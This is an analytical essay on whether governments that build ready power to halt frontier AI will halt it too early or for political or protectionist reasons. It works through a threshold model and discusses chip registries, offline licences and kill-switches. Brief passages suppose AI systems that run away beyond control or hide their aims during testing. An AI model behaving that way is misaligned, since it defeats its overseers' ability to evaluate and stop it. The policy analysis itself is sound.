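# Does having the power to stop AI ready make governments stop it too soon?

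## What is ready enforcement capacity, and who wants it for AI?

Ready enforcement capacity is the information, legal authority, technical means and staff that a government puts in place, before deciding whether to use them, so that it can restrict artificial intelligence (AI) at short notice. Something similar already exists for some other dangerous technologies. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit civil nuclear plants, monitor them by camera and check their stocks of nuclear material even when nobody suspects a weapons programme. For AI, the equivalent exists mostly on paper. PauseAI, which campaigns for a stop to frontier AI development, says in *Building the Pause Button* that no such button exists yet.

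The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, which a handful of companies train in private data centres. Some people worry that these models could help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, or that their makers could lose control of them. People disagree widely about how likely any of this is. The proposals would settle in advance how a government would carry out a halt, which is an order that stops the training, release or operation of a model, temporarily or permanently.

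### The four parts

A government first needs to know which models developers are training, what those models can do, and where the chips are. It would start with little of this information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government that could demand declarations would do better. Even so, at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

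Legal authority is the statute, licence condition or treaty under which an official can give the order and punish a company that ignores it. Technical means make the order effective. They range from the crude, such as a person who can cut the power to a data centre, to the refined, such as a chip that blocks forbidden jobs.

Staff and procedures are easier to overlook. The government needs people who can judge a safety evaluation, and settled rules on who decides to halt AI, on what evidence, and when the halt ends. A critic at the National University of Singapore complained that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had accepted that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, when it ends and who adjudicates, but had specified none of these.

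Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, observe that a government can have visibility into AI development without enforcement power, as when companies disclose information voluntarily, or enforcement power without visibility, as when a law exists but nobody can check compliance. They consider either one inadequate alone. Some advocates of preparation nonetheless choose to seek only visibility.

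### What a halt can stop

Training produces a model from data, and for a frontier model it takes many thousands of specialised chips. To stop a run, officials have to know about it while it is under way, have authority over a company that may not have released anything yet, and be able to verify that the chips have stopped. Compute, the computing power a run uses, is the usual yardstick because officials can measure it. Some regulatory proposals set a first threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, above which a run draws closer scrutiny. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that any such threshold goes out of date quickly, because better algorithms achieve the same abilities with less compute.

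Release means letting outsiders use a model, either through the developer's service or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. While the developer holds the only copy, a government usually needs only a competent evaluation and a legal order to stop a release. No order can recall the weights once they are published, so the government needs the evaluation results before then.

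Operation means running a finished model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though not always selectively. When the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. A model that has spread is much harder to stop. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, discuss tracing a runaway system through its internet addresses and, as a last resort, shutting down parts of the electrical grid, but they concede that finding such a system could be effectively impossible.

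So a halt to release relies on information and law, and a halt to training also needs physical control of chips. A halt to operation can need all four parts within hours. Barnett and colleagues add that governments may have to separately restrict post-training, the later adjustment of an existing model, once dangerous models are in circulation.

### What it costs to act, and two ways to be wrong

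Activation cost is the time, money, legal effort and political capital officials must spend to order a halt. It is high for an agency with no list of data centres, no statute that clearly covers AI and no engineers on staff. That agency must find a power in some older law, brief its political superiors from scratch and prepare for a long court fight. If the same agency had all four parts, ordering a halt might take little more than a signature. Preparation also shortens the lead time, which is the time between deciding to halt and the halt taking effect.

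Activation cost leaves out the damage that a halt does to the company, its customers and everyone who would have gained from the model. Preparation makes a halt easier for officials to order but does not by itself reduce that damage. Much of the disagreement over readiness comes from this difference.

The threshold for acting is the probability of serious danger above which a decision-maker orders a halt. An official who would stop a model over a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe has a lower threshold than one who waits until the odds are better than even. A wrongful halt is one that officials order when the danger was not real. Calling a halt wrongful doesn't imply blame, since officials may have acted sensibly on the evidence they had. A missed halt is a failure to halt when the danger was real. On the same evidence, a lower threshold leads to fewer missed halts but more wrongful ones, whereas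 better evidence can reduce both. A halt can also be motivated, meaning that officials order it wholly or partly for a reason other than the danger, such as punishing a critic or protecting a competitor.

### Building knowledge

In their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well later. They reason that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, nobody knows exactly what risks it will bring, and competent institutions take years to build.

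Most of the measures they want in place beforehand would provide information. Developers would publish their safety policies and confidentially report more sensitive information, such as internal test results, to a federal office. Winter and Bullock think the reporting burden is trivial. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department one email every few months. Auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. The law would protect employees who warn the government of a serious danger, even if the company has broken no rule. Congress would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing models, in statute and fund it properly.

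Winter and Bullock also propose that the government write detailed voluntary standards for protecting model weights and research secrets, which it could make a condition of federal contracts. Security is part of readiness because delaying a model's release doesn't keep its capabilities from a foreign power that has already stolen the weights. They also want the government to have more experts than its present workload justifies, plus a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists whom officials could call in during an emergency.

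The list does not include a new power to shut anything down. Winter and Bullock explain that they left out wider emergency powers because governments might use them to entrench themselves or punish political enemies.

The line is less clear than Winter and Bullock suggest. They also recommend if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, and they want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models the rules cover. Their example is a vetoed California bill, SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. This is a good argument for flexible definitions, but an if-then rule that banned a model's release would in effect be a power to stop. Winter and Bullock say their measures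 don't lend themselves to abuse, but they leave the flexible rules out of the measures they list. The assurance is fair for the other measures, since an evaluation office, for example, can embarrass a company but can't switch off a model.

### Building the power to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants an "Off Switch" for AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe this as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, on demand. It would have to work quickly against a single rogue system or project, and also be able to sustain a global moratorium, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher argue that building it does not commit anyone to using it, and that people who doubt their view of the risks also have reasons to support it.

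Barnett and Scher think human extinction is a likely result of the present course. MIRI's *Summary*, published in April 2026, presents the Off Switch as the place to start if a halt is politically out of reach for now. A disaster that governments read as a warning shot could lead to a short pause, which would give them time to arrange a long moratorium. Governments might also decide not to wait for a disaster. The switch's designers therefore hope to see it used, despite the assurance that it could sit unused. They also concede that governments might abuse it for authoritarian ends. Their table rates that danger as medium, the highest risk rating their preferred scenario receives.

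Barnett and colleagues list the measures that would give governments the power to stop AI. Governments would track where AI chips are, watch or close the factories that make them, and monitor how data centres use them. They would also require developers to report capabilities, keep dangerous model weights from spreading, and restrict some research, even tracking the movements of key researchers. Barnett and colleagues provisionally grade each measure's technological readiness. Shipment tracking, data-centre inspections, restrictions on whole data centres and the verified closure of chip factories get the top grade, meaning they face no technological barrier. Chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own workloads get the lowest, which is for measures without even a working prototype.

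On those grades, the blunt tools are ready and most of the precise ones are not. A government with only the tools of 2025 could shut down a data centre more easily than it could let the harmless work there continue, so a wrongful halt would do more damage. On the political side, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments would find a restriction easier to adopt if they could reliably verify what chips are doing, because permitted work could then continue.

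Al Ramiah and colleagues' Pause Button has the narrower aim of stopping training runs above a set amount of compute. It too would rest on a registry of chips, identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing, and export and production controls. Its most telling component is the offline licence. An authority gives each chip a budget of computation, and software inside the chip counts the operations. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows drastically until a new licence arrives. In ordinary times renewals could be automatic, and officials would order a halt by withholding them. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would take less effort to activate, because the chips stop unless somebody acts. The lead time is however long the remaining budget lasts.

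This is not ready yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that a software version could be ready within a year, but well-funded operators might tamper with it or forge licences. A hardened version needs new or modified chips and several years of research. A developer could also split one large run into many small ones. Another component, model locking, would encrypt a model's weights so that nobody could run the model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. That would control release, but not what the developer does with the model in its own buildings.

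Most detailed plans for international agreements resemble these two more than they resemble *Radical Optionality*. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, four include kill-switches, and four require an authority's approval before training starts. Governments also could not build such a system once and leave it unchanged. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified pause between the United States and China in which each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. In the model, chips keep accumulating even while both sides comply, so the time a trailing country would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. That leaves inspectors less time to notice.

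### One dispute, two questions

The people who want governments to build this capacity disagree about whether and when to use it. PauseAI would use it now and MIRI expects to need it, while Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier development would be bad policy. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that slowing development would probably be good if the world could do it effectively, as quoted in the Internet Governance Project's hostile commentary *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026).

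Critics of readiness expect that if a halt is easy to order, governments will order it too early, for political reasons, or to protect favoured firms. Proponents answer that the purpose of preparing is to let governments act easily and quickly.

That exchange mixes two questions. The first is whether readiness makes governments act sooner and, if so, whether they act on weaker evidence or only with less delay. The second concerns the anticipatory effect, a change in how developers behave because a government could stop them, even if it never does. A company that knows a regulator can stop it tomorrow may test its models more carefully, or it may tell the regulator less.

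## Why might a cheaper halt come too early or for the wrong reasons?

Suppose an official must decide whether to halt a model that may be dangerous. Ordering the halt has an activation cost, K. If the danger is not real, the halt also does damage H, which is what the company, its customers and the public lose by going without the model. If the official lets the model go ahead and the danger is real, the damage is M.

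Call the probability of real danger p. A halt costs K for certain and H with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is K + (1 − p)H. Letting the model go ahead has an expected cost of pM. A disinterested official, who cares only about these quantities, halts when pM is larger than K + (1 − p)H. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

halt if p > (K + H) / (M + H)

The fraction on the right is the official's threshold for acting.

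Doctors have long used a similar rule. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues restate the classic version, which they credit to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Under this rule, a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. If K is zero and M replaces B, the two rules are identical. Pauker and Kassirer later extended the approach to deciding whether to order a test first, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

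Suppose, for illustration, that M is 100 and H is 10, so a missed halt is ten times as bad as a wrongful one. If ordering a halt carried no burden (K = 0), the threshold would be 10/110, or 9%. For an unprepared government with K at 20, the threshold is 30/110, or 27%. Preparation that cuts K to 2 lowers the threshold to 12/110, or 11%.

Being prepared can make it rational to halt a model on weaker evidence of danger, without any abuse of power. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and letting it go ahead has an expected loss of 20. For an unprepared official, halting it has an expected loss of 28 (20 from giving the order, plus an 80% chance of losing 10), so she lets it go ahead. For her prepared colleague the expected loss is only 10, so he halts it. Four out of five halts on such evidence will be wrongful, because the model was safe, but he is still right to order them.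 So we can't tell whether a government is using its powers badly just by counting wrongful halts.

The unprepared official may also be too slow to call a halt from the public's point of view. Part of K is a real expense, such as lawyers' time, but part is political capital, which matters much more to her than to everyone else. Without that part, the public's own threshold is closer to 9% than to 27%.

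### An official with something to gain

Now give the official a private gain, b, from ordering the halt. It might be revenge on a critic, a grateful industry or a good headline. The gain offsets the cost of acting, so the threshold becomes:

(K + H − b) / (M + H)

A private gain of 15 has the same effect as lowering the activation cost, K, by 15. With K at 20, the threshold drops from 27% to 14%. With K at 2, the threshold is negative (−3/110), so the official orders the halt even if she is sure the model is harmless.

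The gain can also be negative. An official who would lose 15 by halting a favoured company's model has a higher threshold for halting than one with no personal stake. Preparation that makes a disliked company very easy to stop may therefore leave a favoured one fairly safe.

| Official's private stake in the halt | Threshold when K = 20 | Threshold when K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 11% |
| Gains 15 | 14% | Below zero |
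| Loses 15 | 41% | 25% |

A high activation cost deters officials from halting for weak or bad reasons. At K = 20, an official who knows there is no danger halts only if she gains more than 30 from it. At K = 2, that threshold falls to 12.

The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson makes a general version of this argument for legislation in *The Price of Public Action* (2008). Courts often know less than the government about whether a policy serves a real need, so he suggests that judges can make constitutionally doubtful policies harder to enact instead of weighing each one themselves. If the government goes ahead anyway, the policy is more likely to serve a significant interest. He compares this to contract law, where a party that must pay damages will break a contract only if doing so is worth more than the damages. The same reasoning would help people outside government judge a halt whose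 evidence is secret. An order that took officials months of work and a fight in court is much better evidence that they took the danger seriously than one that took only a signature.

The cost filters officials by how much they want a halt, whatever their reason. At K = 20, an official with a grudge worth 35 would go ahead, while a disinterested official facing a 20% chance of catastrophe would not. Stephenson also acknowledges that his method is wasteful. Contract damages go to the other party, but the time and money that a government spends on enactment usually compensate nobody for a loss. For a halt, some of the cost is delay, which proponents of readiness regard as the main danger.

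### What the model assumes

The formula needs a value for p, and probably no one has one. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes this objection. An insurer can estimate the probability of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe has neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The gap between 11% and 27% is small compared with that disagreement. The objection doesn't change the direction of the argument, since a lower K still lowers the threshold whatever p is. But it makes the motivated official more worrying, because she can choose an adviser whose estimate exceeds her threshold.

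The definitions of p and M must also fit together. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the medical rule fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is supposed to prevent, because they then count the event twice. An AI agency could make a related mistake. Evaluators might estimate a 20% chance that a model can help build a weapon, which is very different from a 20% chance that somebody builds one. If only one in ten models with that ability led to an attack, the expected damage from a dangerous model would be 10 instead of 100, and the prepared official's threshold would rise from 11% to 60%. An agency that still used 100 would halt far too readily, even without any private motive.

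The model also assumes that a halt averts all the damage. If it averted only half, because a foreign developer carried on with similar work, the thresholds would be 50% for the unprepared official and 20% for the prepared one. The model treats the decision as final, although officials can often wait a week and learn more.

The most generous assumption is that the official counts H in full, because the company and its customers bear that loss and she may never hear from the people who would have benefited from the model. If she ignores H entirely, her threshold is K/M, which is 20% when K is 20 and 2% when K is 2. The activation cost was the only thing discouraging such an official from ordering a halt, and preparation removes most of it.

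Finally, p is fixed in the model, whereas real officials decide how hard to investigate. Stephenson's *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise* (2007) finds that making it harder to act can increase or reduce this effort. An agency that would regulate without further information then learns more before acting, while one that would otherwise leave things alone learns less, because it is less likely to use what it finds.

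The same is true in the running example. Suppose a test reveals for certain whether a model is dangerous. If the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, neither official would halt it untested, and the test is worth 4 to the unprepared official and 4.9 to the prepared one. At 15%, the prepared official would halt without testing, and the test is worth 10.2 to him and 12 to the unprepared one. A cheaper halt therefore encourages investigation of models that seem fairly safe and discourages it for models that already look suspicious, which are the ones officials are likely to stop.

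### Halts that come too early

The disinterested official who stops AI at 11% instead of 27% is acting earlier, but for sound reasons. Critics of readiness fear instead that having the power to stop AI changes how officials see the evidence.

A government might set up an office with evaluators, lawyers and a rehearsed procedure for stopping a release. The evaluators would look for dangerous capabilities and find something troubling in most frontier models, because these models can do so many things. An ambiguous result that might once have led to a phone call to the company would now require someone to recommend for or against a halt in writing. That person would know that investigators will read the recommendation if anything goes wrong, and that people will blame the office more for not using its power than they would if it had never had it.

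In the formula, this fear of blame adds to M. If it adds 50, the prepared official's threshold falls from 11% to 12/160, or 7.5%, which is lower than the public would want even if halts were free to order. Blame can also discourage halts, because a halted company and its customers complain immediately, whereas a missed halt embarrasses nobody until there is a disaster. Which pressure is stronger depends on the agency, and the record of agencies that already have such powers is better evidence on that than reasoning alone.

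Two American cases from the early internet fit the critics' account. Narayanan and Kapoor recall both in a 2026 follow-up to their first essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime with their instructions. For encryption software, by contrast, the government already had export controls it could use. It restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act, a law about weapons. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

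As the screening argument predicts, the measure that had to pass Congress ended up narrower, while the one that rested on an existing power took effect and had to be undone later. But Narayanan and Kapoor chose these cases to argue against intervention, and two cases can't show how often having a power available leads officials to make mistakes. They also mention dynamite, which terrorists used widely after its invention. Those attacks led the federal government to expand surveillance, which Americans came to accept.

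### Halts that punish

A political halt starts when a senior official wants to punish a company for criticising the government, refusing a contract term or employing people the government dislikes. Officials then need a danger to cite, and they will usually find one, because a frontier model's test results nearly always contain something alarming. They can also classify the details. The order takes effect at once. The company may win in court, but only months later, after its customers have left and other companies have learned not to anger the government.

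Private gain can lead an official to halt a model even when she has some real concern about it. If a model has a 5% chance of posing a real danger, a disinterested official would leave it alone whether K is 2 or 20. An official with a private interest would halt it if she stood to gain more than 6.5 when K is 2, or more than 24.5 when K is 20. Such a halt is hard to expose because she can truthfully say that she was worried about the model, and a judge would have to work out whether she was worried enough to justify halting it.

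Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, shares the fear that the government could use a power to shut down models against a company it dislikes. Recent events give this fear some basis. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock described a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company for taking legal positions in a contract negotiation. The government had shut the company out of defence supply chains, or threatened to, and had threatened to force changes to a model.

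These measures fell short of a halt, but they show how hard it would be to write a law that permits only honest uses. Winter and Bullock point out that one might want the executive to take these same steps quickly in a real emergency. The same statutory wording would authorise both honest and dishonest uses. Two months later, a Commerce Department order took two Anthropic models offline, and that order needs to be judged on its own evidence.

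Favouritism does damage that is harder to see. If the government likes a company, the official who might halt its model has something to lose by doing so, and in the table above her threshold is 25% even when the halt is cheap. A government could thus halt a harmless model and overlook a dangerous one, using the same office and tests. People who worry about catastrophe therefore have as much reason to dislike politicised powers as people who worry about liberty.

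### Halts that protect a competitor

A protectionist halt can begin with a company that would profit if a rival's model disappeared, even if there is no quarrel. Suppose a newcomer offers a comparable model at a tenth of the price, or gives away the weights. The established company's safety researchers examine the newcomer's model and find real faults. The company passes the findings to an agency that has few experts of its own, and offers to help with the technical case and perhaps to draft the legal one. Politicians hear that jobs, or the nation's lead in AI, depend on the outcome.

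Such lobbying raises b, because the officials expect gratitude, and lowers K, because somebody else has done the paperwork. It can also hide part of H, because the company advising the agency benefits from the newcomer's lost sales, and the customers who would have paid less are not at the meeting.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting who may have powerful AI, through licences to build or distribute models, bans on publishing weights, or export controls, would concentrate the market. They think concentration is itself a safety problem. If many products depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, much as worms once spread widely because so many computers ran Windows. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that good safety research needs.

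Whether a halt protects incumbents depends on what it forbids. A limit on the size of training runs, like the one the Pause Button would enforce, restricts the richest companies first and gives smaller ones time to catch up. A ban on publishing weights hurts companies whose business depends on publishing them, but not rivals that sell access to models on their own servers. Lobbying would therefore concentrate on which activities to forbid.

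Workers can want protection too. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to ban driverless cars to protect unionised truck drivers, according to *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile survey of AI bills in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. He also sponsors a leading bill to have the federal government examine frontier models before release. Nothing is wrong with holding both views, and his safety concerns may be entirely sincere. But a future official with the same two aims could use the power to examine models to protect jobs, perhaps without noticing.

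### Halts that do not end

A halt meant to last three months may last for decades. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium that became part of a policy of closing all its nuclear plants. Other moratoriums have ended. Biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules, and the US government later lifted its 2014 pause on funding for research that could make certain viruses more dangerous.

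Once a halt is in force, the official who wants to end it must do the paperwork and take the political risk. Suppose she counts that burden as a loss of L. If she lifts the halt and the danger is real, the loss is M. If she keeps it and the danger is not real, the public loses H. She therefore lifts it only when p is below (H − L)/(M + H). With L at 2 and the other numbers as before, that threshold is 8/110, or about 7%. The prepared official would have halted a model at 12%, but would then lift the halt only if the estimate fell below about 7%. If L is 10 or more, she never lifts it.

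Two features of AI could make this worse. Nobody can yet prove that an advanced system is safe, and if the worry is that a system may hide its aims, passing a test is weak evidence of its safety. Chips also keep accumulating while training is suspended, so the longer a halt lasts, the larger the jump in ability officials could expect when it ends, and the more nervous they would be about ending it.

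But H grows with time. If the loss from another year without the model were 30 instead of 10, the official would lift the halt once p fell below 28/130, or 22%. So the worry is strongest where the people who lose most from the halt are scattered or don't know what they are missing. It also depends on whether officials have said in advance what would end the halt. The two research pauses ended when safety rules were available to replace them, but a halt that ends only when somebody proves a model safe can't end that way.

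Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 case against nonproliferation adds a reason why a lasting halt might also spread. By nonproliferation they mean any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so more and more people can break the rules. The government might at first need to watch only a few large data centres, but later it would have to watch many small ones, and keeping the restriction effective would take increasingly draconian measures. Everyone would also have relied on a single barrier. If somebody leaked the weights or found a cheaper way to train, defences elsewhere would be weak because nobody had thought them urgent.

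They would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their own software. Their 2026 essay explains that governments neglect this work because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas restricting an AI company may need only a decision by the president. Governments can therefore pass over the better policy because its activation cost is higher. The simple model leaves this out because its official can only halt or do nothing. Making a halt easier may improve on doing nothing and still draw governments away from an even better policy.

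The same essay challenges supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, and asks whether they would limit open weights, require approval for every release or restrict the movement of researchers. MIRI's researchers have in effect answered, since they plan for escalation and their list of measures goes as far as tracking key researchers.

The argument against nonproliferation is weakest on chips. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Supporters of a power to stop AI think advanced chips are one, at least for the largest training runs. If they are right, a short halt on frontier training could be enforceable, even though a long one would need ever more surveillance. The objection would then still be strong against a permanent regime but much weaker against a pause of a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some measures of this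 kind can buy defenders time.

### The hammer and the reply

Winter and Bullock list these worries as the first objection to their own proposal. Regulators with hammers, they write, might "hallucinate nails." They call the concern legitimate and say they can't promise that nobody will abuse new powers. They argue, however, that deliberately crippling regulators is a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation, and that it would be better to have elected politicians supervise them, through Congress and the White House in the United States and the European Parliament in the European Union. They add that their recommendations, such as reporting rules, evaluations and hiring, do not amount to "weighty substantive authorities" that invite abuse.

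Oversight by elected politicians works well against an overzealous agency. If the head of an evaluation office wants to halt every model that alarms her, a sceptical White House can overrule her. But such oversight is little help when the halt is political, because the person with the grudge may be the one doing the overseeing. In the dispute that Winter and Bullock cite, the department answered to the president. Congress could intervene, but slowly. By their count, it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and a president can veto a bill that limits his powers. Elected oversight could make the problem of protectionist halts worse, since industries lobby elected politicians too.

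The case for preferring knowledge to coercion is more convincing. Better information improves the estimate of p, so it can prevent both wrongful and missed halts, and Winter and Bullock expect a well-informed government to react less heavily in an emergency. But knowledge also makes halts easier. An official who wants to use an old law against a new model needs a technical finding to justify the order, and an evaluation office produces such findings. Where the coercive power already exists, as the June 2026 order showed it does in the United States, information may be what is missing. The same office could protect a company, but only if its findings were public and showed little danger.

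The two kinds of capacity are also hard to keep separate in legislation. Winter and Bullock's example of a proposal for federal evaluations is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, and they regret that nobody in Washington treats such proposals as serious. A critic of the bill writing in Reason interprets it as requiring developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before deploying it, and as letting the department nationalise the technology if it thought certain "adverse scenarios" probable enough. He dislikes the bill, but because it combines the two kinds of capacity, it can look like an evaluation scheme to people who want better information and like a seizure power to people who fear the state.

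Winter and Bullock's reply does little to defend proposals that openly build coercive powers, such as MIRI's Off Switch and the Pause Button's offline licences, because they never meant it to cover such powers. An Off Switch is a major substantive authority by any definition, and in an emergency the elected leader is the person most likely to order its use. To answer the hammer objection, its designers would have to deliberately make a halt harder to order, especially for an official with a grudge rather than good evidence.

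## Why do proponents say that a low cost of acting is the purpose?

Making a halt harder to order would prevent some bad halts, but it would usually delay good ones too, and proponents of readiness base their case on that delay. If a government needs a year to make a halt effective, it must decide a year before the danger arrives, on whatever evidence it has by then. Proponents argue that being able to stop a model overnight lets officials hold off and keep watching.

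### Deciding a year early

In the running example, a missed halt costs 100, a wrongful halt does 10 in damage, and giving the order costs 2. Suppose officials think there is a 15% chance that a model is dangerous, and they expect to know more in a year. There is a one-in-five chance that the new evidence will raise their estimate to 60%, and a four-in-five chance that it will lower it to 3.75%. (These average to 15%, because if officials expected the evidence to raise their estimate on balance, they should have raised it already.) Suppose also that a dangerous model would do no damage until the year is over.

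An unprepared government needs the whole year to find the chips, settle its legal authority and get through the courts. If it waits for the evidence, its halt will come too late, so it has to choose today. Letting the model go ahead has an expected cost of 15, and ordering the halt has an expected cost of 2 + 0.85 × 10, or 10.5. The government therefore orders the halt, with an 85% chance that it is wrongful.

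A prepared government can halt the model in a day, so it waits for more evidence. If the estimate rises to 60%, it halts, with an expected loss of 2 + 0.4 × 10, or 6, compared with 60 if it did nothing. If the estimate falls to 3.75%, it lets the model run, with an expected loss of 3.75, compared with 11.6 if it halted. Its overall expected loss is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3.75, or 4.2. It orders a wrongful halt only if the evidence is alarming but the model is safe, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. But it runs a 3% risk of a missed halt, which the unprepared government avoids by halting at once.

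Each government loses 2 by giving the order, so the whole difference of 6.3 comes from the lead time. Readiness is therefore worth at most 6.3 here, and proponents only have to show that the loss from building it is smaller than that on the same scale.

It is odd, though, to assume that an unprepared government can order a halt at a cost of only 2. If the cost is 20, as in the earlier example, halting today has an expected cost of 28.5, so the government does nothing.

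| Government | What it does | Expected cost | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance of a missed halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a year, order costs 2 | Halts today | 10.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Needs a year, order costs 20 | Never halts | 15 | 0% | 15% |
| Ready at once, order costs 2 | Waits, halts only at 60% | 4.2 | 8% | 3% |

So whether readiness leads to more wrongful halts depends on what the government would have done without it. A ready government orders far fewer wrongful halts than one that would have acted early for fear of being too late, but more than one that would have done nothing. In the second case, the benefit is that it misses fewer necessary halts. Critics tend to have the passive government in mind, and proponents the frightened one. On these numbers, readiness is worth having in both cases.

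The unprepared government could also start work on the halt now and call it off if the evidence is reassuring. The initial cost would be 2 and the expected cost 5.8, nearly as good as being ready. But a government that traces chips and drafts orders before it has decided to halt anything is already building ready enforcement capacity. MIRI wants work on its Off Switch to begin before any decision to halt, because the infrastructure could take years to build. Ordering a halt early is costly only if officials can't easily reverse it, and Winter and Bullock think they often can't, because regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect.

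### If the danger comes sooner, or the evidence doesn't

Waiting is better for the prepared government when nothing goes wrong during the year. Suppose instead that a dangerous model has a chance s of doing its damage while officials wait. The extra loss comes from the 12% of cases in which the danger is real and the evidence would have exposed it in time. If the damage happens in one of those cases, the government loses 100 instead of the 2 it would lose by halting, so the expected loss from waiting becomes 4.2 + 11.76s. When s is 25%, the expected loss is 7.1 from waiting and 10.5 from halting today. The two are equal when s is about 54%.

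Above that, the prepared government should halt at once, even though its evidence leaves an 85% chance that it is wrong. The critics' prediction then comes true, but halting is still the right decision. The unprepared government is worse off because its halt takes effect only after some of the damage is done. Once s passes 30%, it is better off not halting.

The evidence may also not arrive. If there is only a 50% chance that it comes within the year, and the prepared government halts at the end of the year when it hasn't, the government's expected cost is 7.35 and its chance of a wrongful halt is 46.5%. Waiting gains nothing if the evidence never comes.

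Waiting for evidence is also worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision. With K at 2, the threshold for acting is 11%, and the estimate of 15% is already above it. If a year of tests could move the estimate only up to 20% or down to 13.75%, the government would halt either way and might as well do it now. The benefit of waiting comes entirely from the chance that tests lower the estimate below 11%.

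The lead-time argument is the weakest part of the proponents' case when applied to AI, because convincing evidence that a system is safe is rare. A year of testing and use can reveal a lot about whether a model helps amateurs break into computer systems, but perhaps very little about whether it is hiding its aims. The argument therefore works much better for dangers that officials can measure.

### Regulating late and harshly

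Winter and Bullock argue that an unprepared government is likely to act late and clumsily. They think some government control of a technology with major military uses is inevitable, and point out that even committed libertarians would struggle to defend a private right to buy nuclear weapons. If regulation is coming anyway, developers have as much reason as everyone else to want it done competently. A government without the capacity to regulate well might ignore the issue until it suddenly became obvious that AI was about to transform society, and then impose rules that were far too harsh. Or it might harm the industry without protecting anyone.

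Proponents expect governments to recognize the danger late because institutions handle exponential growth badly. In early 2020, epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 because it was less prevalent than flu. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

Winter and Bullock take their example of a late response from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He predicts that the US government will recognize the danger, bar private companies from working on the most powerful systems, and spend trillions of dollars on a state-run project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock compare this to a student staying up all night before an exam. They are less certain than he is that this will happen, but they think such a project would go better with experienced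 staff and good information. They also think a government with other options would be less likely to resort to it.

In the model, a clumsy halt has a larger H, the damage done by an unnecessary halt. Suppose an improvised order closes whole data centres, with an H of 30, while a prepared government would stop only one model, with an H of 10. At a 60% chance of danger, the expected loss is 14 for the improvised halt and 6 for the precise one. Both are worth ordering, but if there is no danger, the improvised halt does three times as much damage.

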